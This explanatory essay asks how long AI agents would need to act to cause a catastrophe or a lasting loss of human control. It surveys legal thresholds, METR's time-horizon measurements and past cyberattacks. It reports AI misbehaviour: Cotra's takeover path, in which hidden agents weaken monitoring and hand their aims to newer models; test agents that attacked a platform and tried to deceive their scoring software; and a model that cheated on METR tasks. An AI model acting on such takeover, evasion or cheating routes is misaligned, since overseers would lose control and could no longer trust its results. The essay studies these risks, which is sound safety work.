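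An attacker can sometimes take over many devices without access to a well-protected system, as the networks of hijacked webcams and routers show. But three million webcams give an attacker far less power over people's lives than access to the control room of one water company. Attackers used those networks to launch hundreds of thousands of attacks, mainly by flooding targets with traffic, and caused significant financial losses before police in the United States, Germany and Canada dismantled them.

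Attackers may also have reasons to hold back. Kevin Mandia, founder of the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, told reporters for Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that he expects a major attack to hit a few targets or one industry, because using the best methods on everything at once would waste them. This reasoning fits a government that wants to keep its tools for later, but it fits an attacker with no interest in the future much less well and does not apply to a malfunction.

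Fast shocks have also been recoverable so far. Share prices rebounded within minutes in the 2010 flash crash. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike cost perhaps billions of dollars in 2024, according to the insurer Allianz Commercial (2026), but the affected companies resumed work. Allianz also cites an estimate by Lloyd's, the London insurance market, that a major global cyberattack could cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years. That would be a terrible loss, but less than 1% of world output a year.

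Jurkovic, who writes about AI risk, gives a 60% chance that by 1 July 2027 a cyberattack will do more damage than the costliest so far, the NotPetya malware of 2017, to which $10 billion in damage is attributed. The estimate falls to 10% for an attack ten times as costly as NotPetya, and to 1% for an AI-enabled biological weapon that eventually kills more people than COVID-19 did. These are one person's quick guesses. Even the $100 billion attack would cause only a small fraction of the loss in the Lloyd's scenario.

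Past recoveries are weaker evidence than they look, because in most of these cases nobody was trying to prevent recovery. After the CrowdStrike update, electricity, telephones and engineers were still available, and no opponent was undoing the repairs. Cybersecurity specialists do not rule out something worse. ASIS International's *Global Catastrophic Malware Attack Would Be Shocking, Not Impossible, Study Suggests* describes a survey of 93 experts, mostly from American organisations and large companies, who considered extreme outcomes as well as average ones. An attack that also damaged the means of repair would have few precedents, so we can infer little from past recoveries about how people would cope.

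## One enormous loss or permanent loss of control

Researchers use "AI catastrophe" for two outcomes that differ in whether people can recover. In a one-off catastrophe, a single event causes very large deaths or losses, but the survivors remain in charge and can rebuild. In lasting disempowerment, humanity permanently loses control of its future, even if nobody dies. People who say that an hour of action is enough often have a one-off catastrophe in mind, sometimes one that costs a few billion dollars. Those who say that an agent would need months often mean 100 million deaths or a takeover. The two groups could therefore agree about what AI agents can do and still disagree about whether a catastrophe is possible.

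### How high the published bars are

The lowest thresholds are in American state law. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The threshold is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the act in an online collection of AI laws. The New York State Senate's original text of the RAISE Act set the threshold at 100 or more casualties or at least $1 billion in damages, but its amended text uses California's numbers. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, and enforcement begins on 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

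Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, set a higher bar. He wanted to identify the AI abilities for which companies should commit in advance to expensive safeguards, or to delaying a model until the safeguards are ready. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial" likelihood of causing more than $100 billion in damage to society, a "substantial" likelihood of causing more than $10 billion, or both.

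The 2,000-hour argument uses a far higher threshold of 100 million deaths. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as one or more general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition doesn't depend on deaths or money.

| Definition | What has to happen | Must the loss be permanent? |
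|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion of property damage, in one incident | No |
| Karnofsky | A nontrivial likelihood of over $100 billion of damage, and/or a substantial likelihood of over $10 billion | No |
| The 2,000-hour argument | 100 million deaths, or something worse | No |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | AI systems operate outside anyone's control | No, but regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible |
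| Lasting disempowerment | Humanity loses control of its future | Yes |

One hundred million deaths is two million times the casualty figure in the state laws, so evidence that an agent could exceed the legal threshold is almost no evidence that it could kill 100 million people. Financial damage is also a poor guide to whether people would lose control. The $3.5 trillion cyberattack in the Lloyd's scenario would do 35 times as much damage as Karnofsky's higher figure, but people would still be in charge afterwards.

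The state laws don't count every loss above their dollar thresholds. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft. If an agent followed a supervisor's careless instruction and destroyed $5 billion of data, the incident would probably not count, although people who emphasise access worry about this kind of fast accident. New York's act also excludes falls in the value of shares, so it would not count the 2010 flash crash, which briefly erased $1 trillion in share value.

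Karnofsky's bar takes into account how people would respond to the harm. He notes that if criminals used AI for large-scale fraud, the early cases might lead banks to improve their detection before the damage became very large. Harm that builds up over many short episodes therefore meets his bar only if defenders adapt too slowly.

Definitions of loss of control vary even more. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues compared the published definitions and found no common one. Some refer to control and others to oversight, and they differ on whether people could regain what they lost. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on a literal reading, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails has already caused a loss-of-control event. Stix and colleagues distinguish "bounded" loss of control, which is severe and hard to contain but possible to end, from "strict"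 loss of control, which is severe and permanent.

The *International AI Safety Report* has also changed its definition of loss of control. In the 2025 edition, it meant that there was "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition includes cases where people regain control at enormous expense, for example by switching off a large share of the world's data centres for a month. Such a case would be a one-off catastrophe. Only the word "impossible" in the 2026 definition corresponds to lasting disempowerment. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its response planning on the same distinction, and adds that even an irreversible loss would not always lead to extinction.

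The international report also says that loss of control requires AI systems to have abilities that let them undermine human control and to use those abilities to do so. The 2025 edition's examples of such abilities include autonomous planning and more advanced programming. It gives no minimum task length for either, so any argument that loss of control requires a long horizon has to rest on what an AI system would need to do to keep control.

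### Winning, holding and defending control

An agent that causes a one-off catastrophe only has to act until the damage is done, because shutting it down afterward does not bring back the dead. But if an agent seizes control and people shut it down an hour later, they are back in charge.

Lasting control therefore seems to require three things. An AI system would have to win control by gaining enough money, computing power, weapons or influence over the people who command them. To hold that control, it would have to keep its computers running when people own the buildings, generate the electricity and replace the broken parts. It would also have to defend its position against opponents who could try a new method each time one failed. Soldiers can occupy the presidential palace and the television station in one night, but their coup fails if the rest of the army and the civil service refuse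 their orders the following week.

The best evidence on whether current agents could hold an unauthorised position comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed whether the agents could have started a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents that nobody had approved or knew about, and kept it going despite the companies' security and monitoring. It considered the agents' abilities, whether they might try, and whether the safeguards would stop them.

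METR concluded that small rogue deployments were plausible but highly robust ones were not, so the agents might have gained a foothold but probably could not have kept it if people had made a serious effort to remove them. This supports the view that holding control is harder than starting to take it, though only for the models of early 2026. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026.

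The companies also had some influence over what METR published. They could withdraw without public notice and redact confidential information, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and does not think these limits changed them.

### Cotra's path through successive models

In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had just helped investigate how OpenAI's test agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face that July, described how a rogue deployment might lead to a takeover. She was giving her personal view. With some steps that a reader filled in, the path runs:

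1. Agents inside an AI company set up a hidden deployment and keep it running.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring systems that might expose it.
3. The company, unaware of this, keeps supplying computing power and building better models. The agents bring the new models into the deployment and try to give them the same aims.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the deployment controls its operations and the development of future models.
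5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on AI systems, which lets the deployment seize hard power.

Cotra thought the most capable agents would probably be able to establish such a deployment within six months, but she gave no date for the later steps. She reasoned that the July agents had gone far beyond the cheating that researchers had documented half a year earlier. They cooperated on a much larger scale, pursued more ambitious goals and tried harder to deceive the software that scored them. She argued that another jump of the same size could motivate agents to maintain a hidden deployment.

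On this path, no single agent needs to work coherently for years. Individual agents can start and stop while the deployment continues, and the company does most of the work of making the deployment more capable. AIs keep control through a form of chaining, in which new models take over from old ones.

The process would still take a long time. If a company produced a new generation of models every four months and the deployment needed three generations, people would have a year to discover it. If the agents had an 80% chance of staying hidden and passing on their aims in each generation, they would have about an even chance of surviving all three. At 50% per generation, that would fall to one in eight. These figures are illustrative. Later models might be better at hiding, but the company could also use them to look for rogue agents.

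One reader listed possible routes to a takeover, including a coup by robots and a threat to launch nuclear weapons, and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra seemed to have predicted only the hidden deployment for that period. That answers the doubt about timing, but it is still not obvious how control of an AI company would lead to control of an army.

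A more fundamental doubt was whether the July agents were "rogue" at all. One reader suggested that they were just trying very hard to complete their task and hid information because it helped. If so, agents might have no reason to maintain a deployment after the task ended. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have played a longer game if they had been trying to fool human investigators. But her path requires more than this ability, because the agents must also have lasting aims that they would pass to the next model. Her argument probably depends mainly on whether agents develop such aims.

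### Whether one short act could be decisive

One could reply that a short period of action is enough even for a permanent loss, because control doesn't need defending if nobody can contest it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment. After extinction, nobody would be left to resist. After an irreversible collapse, people might survive but lack the means to rebuild, so the AI system that caused it could stop working without changing the outcome.

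This reply is correct, but it depends on an extraordinarily destructive act. People live in many places and very different circumstances, and some could adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Showing that an AI system could cause a severe disaster is only part of that explanation. A short act could be enough only if its effects kept spreading without further help and people could not stop them.

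An agent might instead copy itself to computers outside its developer's control. The copying might take only hours, and people might never be sure that they had found every copy. But each copy would need computers, electricity and money while investigators looked for it. After escaping, the AI systems would therefore still have to win a long contest with the people trying to stop them.

A short act could also come at the end of a long process. If armed forces already depended on AI systems, as in the last step of Cotra's path, seizing power might take only minutes. Like the technician with administrator rights, the AI systems would already have the access they needed, because people would have spent years giving it to them.

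### Losing control without any long episode

People could also lose control without any coordinated attempt by AI systems to take it. According to the summary in *Signals in the Noise*, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that even incremental improvements in AI could eventually disempower humanity, as people steadily lose influence over the systems that run society.

A government that needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers has to give some weight to what they want. If AI systems did most of the fighting and administration and produced most of the wealth, leaders could ignore the public more easily. This could happen even if each system did its job well and worked for only a few seconds at a time, approving a loan or sorting a benefits claim. People would lose influence through millions of separate decisions to use AI, each of which seemed reasonable to the person who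 made it.

This is a strong objection to the idea that lasting disempowerment requires an AI system with a long time horizon. It is a much weaker argument that disempowerment could happen quickly, since organisations would probably take years to delegate so much, and people could change their minds during that time. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to make decisions, the ability to replace an AI system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when none of these offers a realistic way to reverse it.

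Competition might keep people from taking back control while they still can. A company that returned decisions to human staff could lose customers to a faster rival, and a government might fear falling behind another country. The main question is therefore whether people would be willing and able to reverse changes that benefit them in the short term, which no test of an AI system's task length can measure.

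### How strong the evidence is

Nobody has seen an AI system hold control against determined people, so researchers have to rely on tests of abilities and tendencies that might contribute to it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 studies of eight such properties. Three members of the team independently rated whether each study measured the property it was meant to, covered the whole of that property, and had results that would apply outside the test. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

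Loss of control was judged "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not an estimate of probability. Six properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, received the same rating. The evidence leaned against situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances. The evidence on autonomous replication, in which a model makes and maintains copies of itself, was only "speculative" because the two available studies pointed in opposite directions. This gap is important because copies elsewhere would make an AI system much harder to shut down.

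The studies covered models available up to mid-2025, so they predate the agents that worried METR and Cotra. None received a high rating for how well its results apply outside the test, and the reviewers suspect nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties. The reviewers also left out "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate decisions until effective oversight becomes impractical. Their review therefore gives some evidence about the first steps of Cotra's path but almost none about gradual disempowerment.

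In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which models were most likely to escape control. They scored 13 models on misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran 400 simulated cases, counting a failure when a model completed a harmful objective undetected by a monitoring model. The combined scores had a correlation of 0.84 with average failure rates, but only 0.57 across individual scenarios.

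The higher figure is based on only 13 models, and the same researchers designed both the scores and the simulations around the same traits. A model also counted as having escaped control once it got past a single monitor that reviewed its completed work. The results are useful evidence about whether a model could start something harmful unnoticed, but they do not show whether it could stay in control after people found out.

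### The minimum duration under each bar

An agent that already has the necessary access could probably meet the thresholds in state law within minutes. A single action with enough reach could do $1 billion of damage, as the faulty CrowdStrike update probably did without any attacker, and the agent would not have to defend the result.

Karnofsky's $100 billion figure is ten times the damage attributed to NotPetya. One action could start a loss that large, but much of it would probably build up over days or weeks while businesses stayed closed. Unless the damage spread by itself or was very slow to repair, the agent would have to keep interfering with repairs after its first action.

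The same condition is much harder to meet for 100 million deaths, because people would put enormous effort into restoring food, water and power. An agent that had to keep undoing their repairs for weeks would face most of the difficulties described in the 2,000-hour argument.

Lasting disempowerment requires control to persist for as long as people might try to take it back, so it probably involves months or years of activity unless a disaster leaves nobody able to try. That activity could come from one AI system with a very long time horizon, a rogue deployment whose agents replace one another, or institutions that keep delegating decisions to systems that each work for seconds. Short time horizons are good evidence against a takeover by one system working alone. They are weaker evidence against a takeover by a rogue deployment, because its agents may be able to hand over their work to one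 another, and they offer almost no protection against gradual disempowerment through delegation.

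## What measured task length does and does not show about danger

Both sides of this argument rely on METR's time horizon, often as a single number of hours. People who find a 16-hour horizon reassuring assume that success rates drop quickly on much longer work, while people who worry about an hour of well-placed action assume that an agent rarely fails at short jobs. The tasks behind METR's figures for most of 2026 provide little evidence for either assumption, because none takes a person more than 30 hours and there are too few to reveal rare failures.

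### How METR calculates a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes a human, METR first pays professionals to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If nobody tried the task or nobody finished it, a researcher estimates the time. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used in 2026 until it added much longer tasks in November, has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. The tasks range from one second of human work to more than 20 hours. Each agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

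METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives a formula for the chance of success that is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon (the task length at which the formula gives a one-half chance of success), and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely, and it gives each task in a large family less weight so that similar tasks do not dominate the fit. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

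The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) implies that the odds of failure grow by a factor of about 1.8 with each doubling of task length. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would therefore fail about 1.8 times for every success on 32-hour tasks, a success rate of about 36%.

Two numbers determine the fitted curve, and the 80% horizon is calculated from that curve rather than measured separately. If an agent gets better at the hardest tasks and nothing else changes, the curve becomes shallower and the agent's 80% horizon can fall.

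### How far the 2026 values can move

METR calculates a 95% confidence interval for each estimate by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts and refitting the curve. The intervals have widened as agents' measured task lengths have approached those of the longest tasks in the suite.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
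| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | Unreliable above 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, does not take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for many of those are guesses. A METR experiment shows how fragile the figure is. A researcher altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made it strictly better than the real model, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The real model's occasional failures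 on trivial tasks had flattened the fitted curve of success against task length, which raised the 50% horizon.

Other choices also change the figure. Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR uses only the tasks it has kept private. METR also found that about 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are probably there partly because someone overestimated them. Correcting for this might reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR is very unsure how much. ErnestScribbler found an error in the other direction. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raises horizons by 28–47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any single value.

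The three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol conflict for a different reason, which is how cheating attempts were counted. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same scaffold. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit is 11,400 hours. Counting them as failures makes sense for judging whether the model can do the work, but a rogue agent would not have to follow the rules, so this choice may hide a real ability to get round obstacles. Counting them as successes can overstate the model's ability, because a model that finds the answer in a badly protected file has not shown that it can do 200 hours of work.

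### What Kwa's list of limits rules out

Thomas Kwa, one of the main researchers behind the metric, published a list of its limits through METR in January 2026. He first corrects the common mistake of treating the horizon as the time an AI system can work independently. His other points matter more here because they concern the kinds of work the metric covers.

Horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR found that horizons for mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models interpret images poorly. If that ratio still held, an agent with a 16-hour software horizon would have a horizon of 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. A plan that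 needed several kinds of skill would be limited by the agent's weakest skill, unless the agent could pay or persuade someone else to do that part.

For some kinds of work, a time horizon is meaningless because models don't fail much more often on longer tasks. When OpenAI tested models on a set of paid software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with the models' success rate, although price should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours. Kwa says he still doesn't know why. METR excludes a domain from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28.

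METR's tasks are also self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve collaboration. Kwa asks whether a three-year horizon would mean that an AI could do a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager or with none. METR had no tasks with back-and-forth between an agent and a person that could settle this. An agent working in secret against its owner's wishes would have to work without that feedback.

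Nobody can yet fit a horizon at 99% reliability. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than Time Horizon 1.1 has for all lengths together. The tasks would also need to be nearly free of errors, because if 2% were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98% and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Ord's constant failure rate

METR's curve describes how success falls with task length without explaining why. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), offered a simple mechanism: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. Success then decays like a radioactive material:

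success = 0.5^(t/H)

If a long task were a chain of similar subtasks and failing any one of them ruined the whole, the 50% horizon H would be the agent's half-life, and its chance of success would halve with each additional H of task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) similarly says that agents struggle more to string actions together than to perform single steps.

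If H is 16 hours, an 80-hour task is five half-lives long, so the agent finishes it about 3% of the time. It is 98% reliable only on tasks of up to about 28 minutes (16 hours × ln 0.98 / ln 0.5), and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

The formula also predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, or about 5 hours. The measured figure for Claude Mythos Preview is 3 hours 6 minutes, although Naam puts it at about 4 hours. Both are below the prediction, so the agent fails more often on tasks of a few hours than it would at a constant failure rate. If the measurements are right, its failure rate must be higher early in a task and lower later.

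A reanalysis of METR's data by Hamilton (2026) points the same way. Hamilton used the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying survival, which adds a number κ to Ord's formula:

success = 0.5^((t/H)^κ)

The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the work goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1, as with a car part that wears out. Hamilton found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted that the constant rate he had used was probably wrong. The two Mythos Preview figures fit a κ of about 0.69, which is within Hamilton's range.

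There are two reasons to interpret the mismatch cautiously. First, METR's fitting method tends to make 80% horizons too short, and METR found that reasonable alternatives raise them by up to 100% for recent models. An increase of two thirds would bring Mythos Preview's figure up to Ord's prediction. Second, a falling failure rate could come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose each task has its own constant failure rate per hour, which is much lower for some tasks than for others. Most successes on long tasks would then come from the easy ones, and the average failure rate would appear to fall over time even though the rate on each task stayed the same. In that case, an agent that got through the first week of a difficult project would be just as likely to fail in the second.

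The choice of curve makes little difference near the middle but a very large difference at the ends. The table uses a 16-hour horizon and, for Hamilton's and METR's curves, an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

| | Ord's constant rate | Hamilton's falling rate (κ = 0.69) | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 98% success | 28 minutes | 6 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Longest task at 80% success | 5 h 9 min | 3 h 6 min | 3 h 6 min |
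| Chance of finishing an 80-hour task | 3% | 12% | 20% |
| Chance of finishing a 2,000-hour task | Less than 1 in 10³⁷ | About 1 in 300 million | About 1 in 60 |

The last row gives a reason to doubt the 2,000-hour argument, because the coin-toss calculation that makes a year-long project look hopeless depends on Ord's curve. On METR's curve, the same agent would succeed about once in 60 attempts. That figure is probably far too high, since it extrapolates to tasks more than 60 times longer than any in Time Horizon 1.1, but the data do not rule it out. Hamilton found that the Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well.

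High reliability on short tasks is just as uncertain. The two curves differ more at high reliability when each is fitted to all the data than they do in the table, where both pass through the same two points. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's.

### Human hours and hours on the clock

In all these formulas, t is the time a human would need for the task, so the agent's speed affects how long people have to notice an attempt but not its chance of finishing. At ten times human speed, an attempt at an 80-hour task would last eight hours, so a horizon of weeks does not mean people would have weeks to respond.

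An AI agent that writes code quickly must still wait for a bank to approve a transfer, a supplier to deliver a part or a colleague to answer an email. Preparation that depends on other people might therefore take an agent nearly as long as it would take a human, while an action carried out entirely in software could take a small fraction of the human time. METR does not publish precise speeds because they vary so much with the agent's setup and the company running the model.

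METR's professionals start without prior context, so their times probably overstate how long an expert who knows the system would need. Naam cites an estimate that the gap could be as much as tenfold. A task that takes a newcomer 16 hours might then take the expert less than two. An agent working at four times the newcomer's speed would take four hours, so the expert could still be faster.

### Average success, worst case and opponents

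A company deciding whether to hand work to an agent cares about its average performance and probably wants a success rate well over 50%. For a harmful agent that could keep trying unnoticed, a 10% chance per attempt would be enough. An agent that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 10% of the time on tasks of 53 hours on Ord's curve, 91 hours on Hamilton's and about 216 hours on METR's. It could therefore occasionally finish projects about three to thirteen times as long as its headline 50% horizon.

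For showing that a model is safe, the upper end of the interval is more appropriate than the middle. For Claude Opus 4.6, that means using 66 hours instead of 12. METR did this when it projected a 20-hour ceiling for OpenAI's models. But the interval covers only the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks and from random variation between runs. It doesn't account for dangerous projects that might need skills outside the suite, or for possible errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans.

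Neither reading accounts for an opponent. Ord notes that METR's original tasks involved no interaction with other agents and only lax limits on resources. In the tests, an agent that gets through the difficult early part of a task is less likely to fail later on. An agent that people are looking for may instead become more likely to fail over time, because its chance of being caught could grow as evidence builds up. Its κ would then be above 1, like the car part's, and all three curves in the table would overstate its chances on a long project. This seems the best reason to discount METR's curve at 2,000 hours, and it fits METR's finding that agents are weaker at stealth and at modelling adversaries than at checkable technical work.

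Measured task length needs less discounting when an agent finishes before anyone knows that something is wrong, because the system it is attacking stays much the same while it works, as in a test. For the execution phase of an attack, METR's curve could therefore be a reasonable guide to whether the agent would carry out the steps correctly.

### Tidy tasks and the case for lower estimates

Naam uses data from inside AI companies to argue that the metric overstates what agents can do. Based on those data, agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. Estimates on METR's scale, derived from the models' scores on other benchmarks, are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

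Some of this gap arises because employees of an AI company know their own systems, so they finish tasks in fewer hours than METR's newcomers. If that difference were the full tenfold, it would account for most of the gap, and the messiness of real work would account for the remaining factor of three or four. There are good reasons to expect such a remainder. Kwa points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI developers train heavily on such tasks. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic checks do. Newsroom America reports that, in METR's November update, models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

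Much harmful work would be messy in the same way. An agent trying to raise money or persuade an official would get no automatic signal that it was on the right track. Other harmful work, such as disabling a machine, would not be messy, because the agent can check whether the machine has stopped. The case for a lower estimate is therefore strong when an agent must prepare a catastrophe from nothing, but weaker for technical steps whose results are obvious at once.

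### Short actions and the case for higher estimates

METR scores a task by how long it takes a person, regardless of its consequences. Correcting one line of code and wiping a company's records could each take a person a minute, so both tasks would sit at the same point on the curve. The agent in the table would complete a one-minute task more than 99% of the time on all three curves, so raising its horizon from 16 hours to 160 would barely change its ability to do such tasks.

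The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to its difficulty over much of the range where short harmful actions fall. Fithian refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Agents probably became able to do half-hour tasks soon after they could do very short ones, and many actions with large effects take a skilled person less than half an hour.

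Accidents depend on the part of the curve that Kwa considers currently impossible to fit. On Hamilton's curve, an agent with a 16-hour horizon fails about 0.6% of one-minute tasks. If its owner gave it 500 such tasks a day on a live system, it would fail about three a day. Most of those failures would probably just leave a task undone, but the rest could do as much damage as the agent's permissions allowed. METR's scoring counts a backup that never ran and a database that the agent erased by mistake the same way, as one failed attempt each.

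## Cyberattacks and sabotage that took months to prepare and minutes to carry out

People who think an hour of action is enough assume that somebody else can do the preparation. Five past operations, all planned and run without AI agents, show how much preparation there can be. Investigators have reconstructed each in enough detail to separate the months of preparation from the damage itself.

### Stuxnet and the Ukrainian blackouts

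Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. The security company Symantec found signs that its makers were at work as early as November 2005 and had released a version by November 2007. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), based on three years of analysis by the industrial control systems specialist Ralph Langner, reports that the later version attacked about once a month. One attack lasted 15 minutes and the next lasted 50, and the centrifuges ran normally in between.

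Langner thinks the attackers kept the damage small on purpose. They could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but that would have given them away, so they wore the machines out and let Iran's engineers blame themselves. He estimates that this delayed Iran's programme by two years, but concedes that the actual effect at the plant is unclear. Iran did replace about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) describes Stuxnet as a possible but unproven cause.

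On 23 December 2015, intruders struck three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour, taking at least 27 substations offline and cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint report by the American electricity industry's security centre (E-ISAC) and the SANS training institute, dates the start of the operation to March 2015, about nine months earlier. BlueDot Impact's figure of a year and a half inside the grid is about twice as long.

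Lee and Conway, two of the investigators, wrote in *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack* that the attack took 20 people and 45 minutes and reached more than 50 substations. Crews restored power within six hours because they still knew how to run the grid by hand, but the companies went without automation for almost a year.

The attackers struck again in December 2016 and blacked out part of Kyiv, mainly through a single substation. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an Attack*, dates the intrusion to October 2016 at the latest and possibly as early as January. The attackers reached the network that controls the equipment on 1 December and caused the blackout on 17 December. This time software did the switching, at an hour its makers had set in advance. Lee and Conway say the software could do in 45 seconds what had taken 20 people 45 minutes.

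The blackout lasted only about an hour, according to OT Security Notes (2026), a set of university lecture notes. SecurityWeek reports that Slowik later concluded the attackers had hoped to cause wider outages and physically damage equipment, but that part of the attack failed.

It is also not quite certain that the software caused the blackout. Dragos, the security company Lee runs, considered this confirmed, but in E-ISAC and SANS's *Modular ICS Malware* (2017), two analysts rated it only "possibly true" because the grid company had not said whether it found the software on its systems. Lee took no part in that rating.

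### A bank theft and a patient contributor

In February 2016, thieves ordered the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to pay out about $951 million belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. They sent 35 payment orders between 8.36 one evening and 3.59 the next morning, according to the Dhaka newspaper The Daily Star. The New York bank blocked most of the orders, but $101 million went out, $81 million of it to the Philippines.

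In May 2015, someone opened the accounts that would receive the $81 million in four men's names, then left them untouched for nine months, according to a timeline by the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ, 2020). The thieves also chose a weekend followed by a bank holiday in the Philippines. Bangladesh Bank sent its stop orders only on Monday 8 February, Financial Advisor reports, and three years later it had recovered just $15 million (Reuters, 2019). American prosecutors charged a North Korean man, Park Jin Hyok, as a member of the state-backed Lazarus Group, according to Finextra's *US charges North Korean over Bangladesh Bank hack*.

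XZ Utils is a free compression program included in many versions of the Linux operating system. The Intercept (2024) reports that someone calling themselves Jia Tan began contributing to it by late 2021 and eventually became co-maintainer, able to add code without anyone else's approval. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox on research!rsc, shows that Tan did diligent and useful work for more than two years, then used the position to hide code in the program that would have let whoever controlled it run any command on other people's computers. Other developers exposed the code in spring 2024, before any known use.

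| Operation | Preparation | Execution | People | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About two years before the first known release | Runs of 15 and 50 minutes, a month apart | Unknown, with a state's resources | Perhaps 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them, with an estimated two-year delay |
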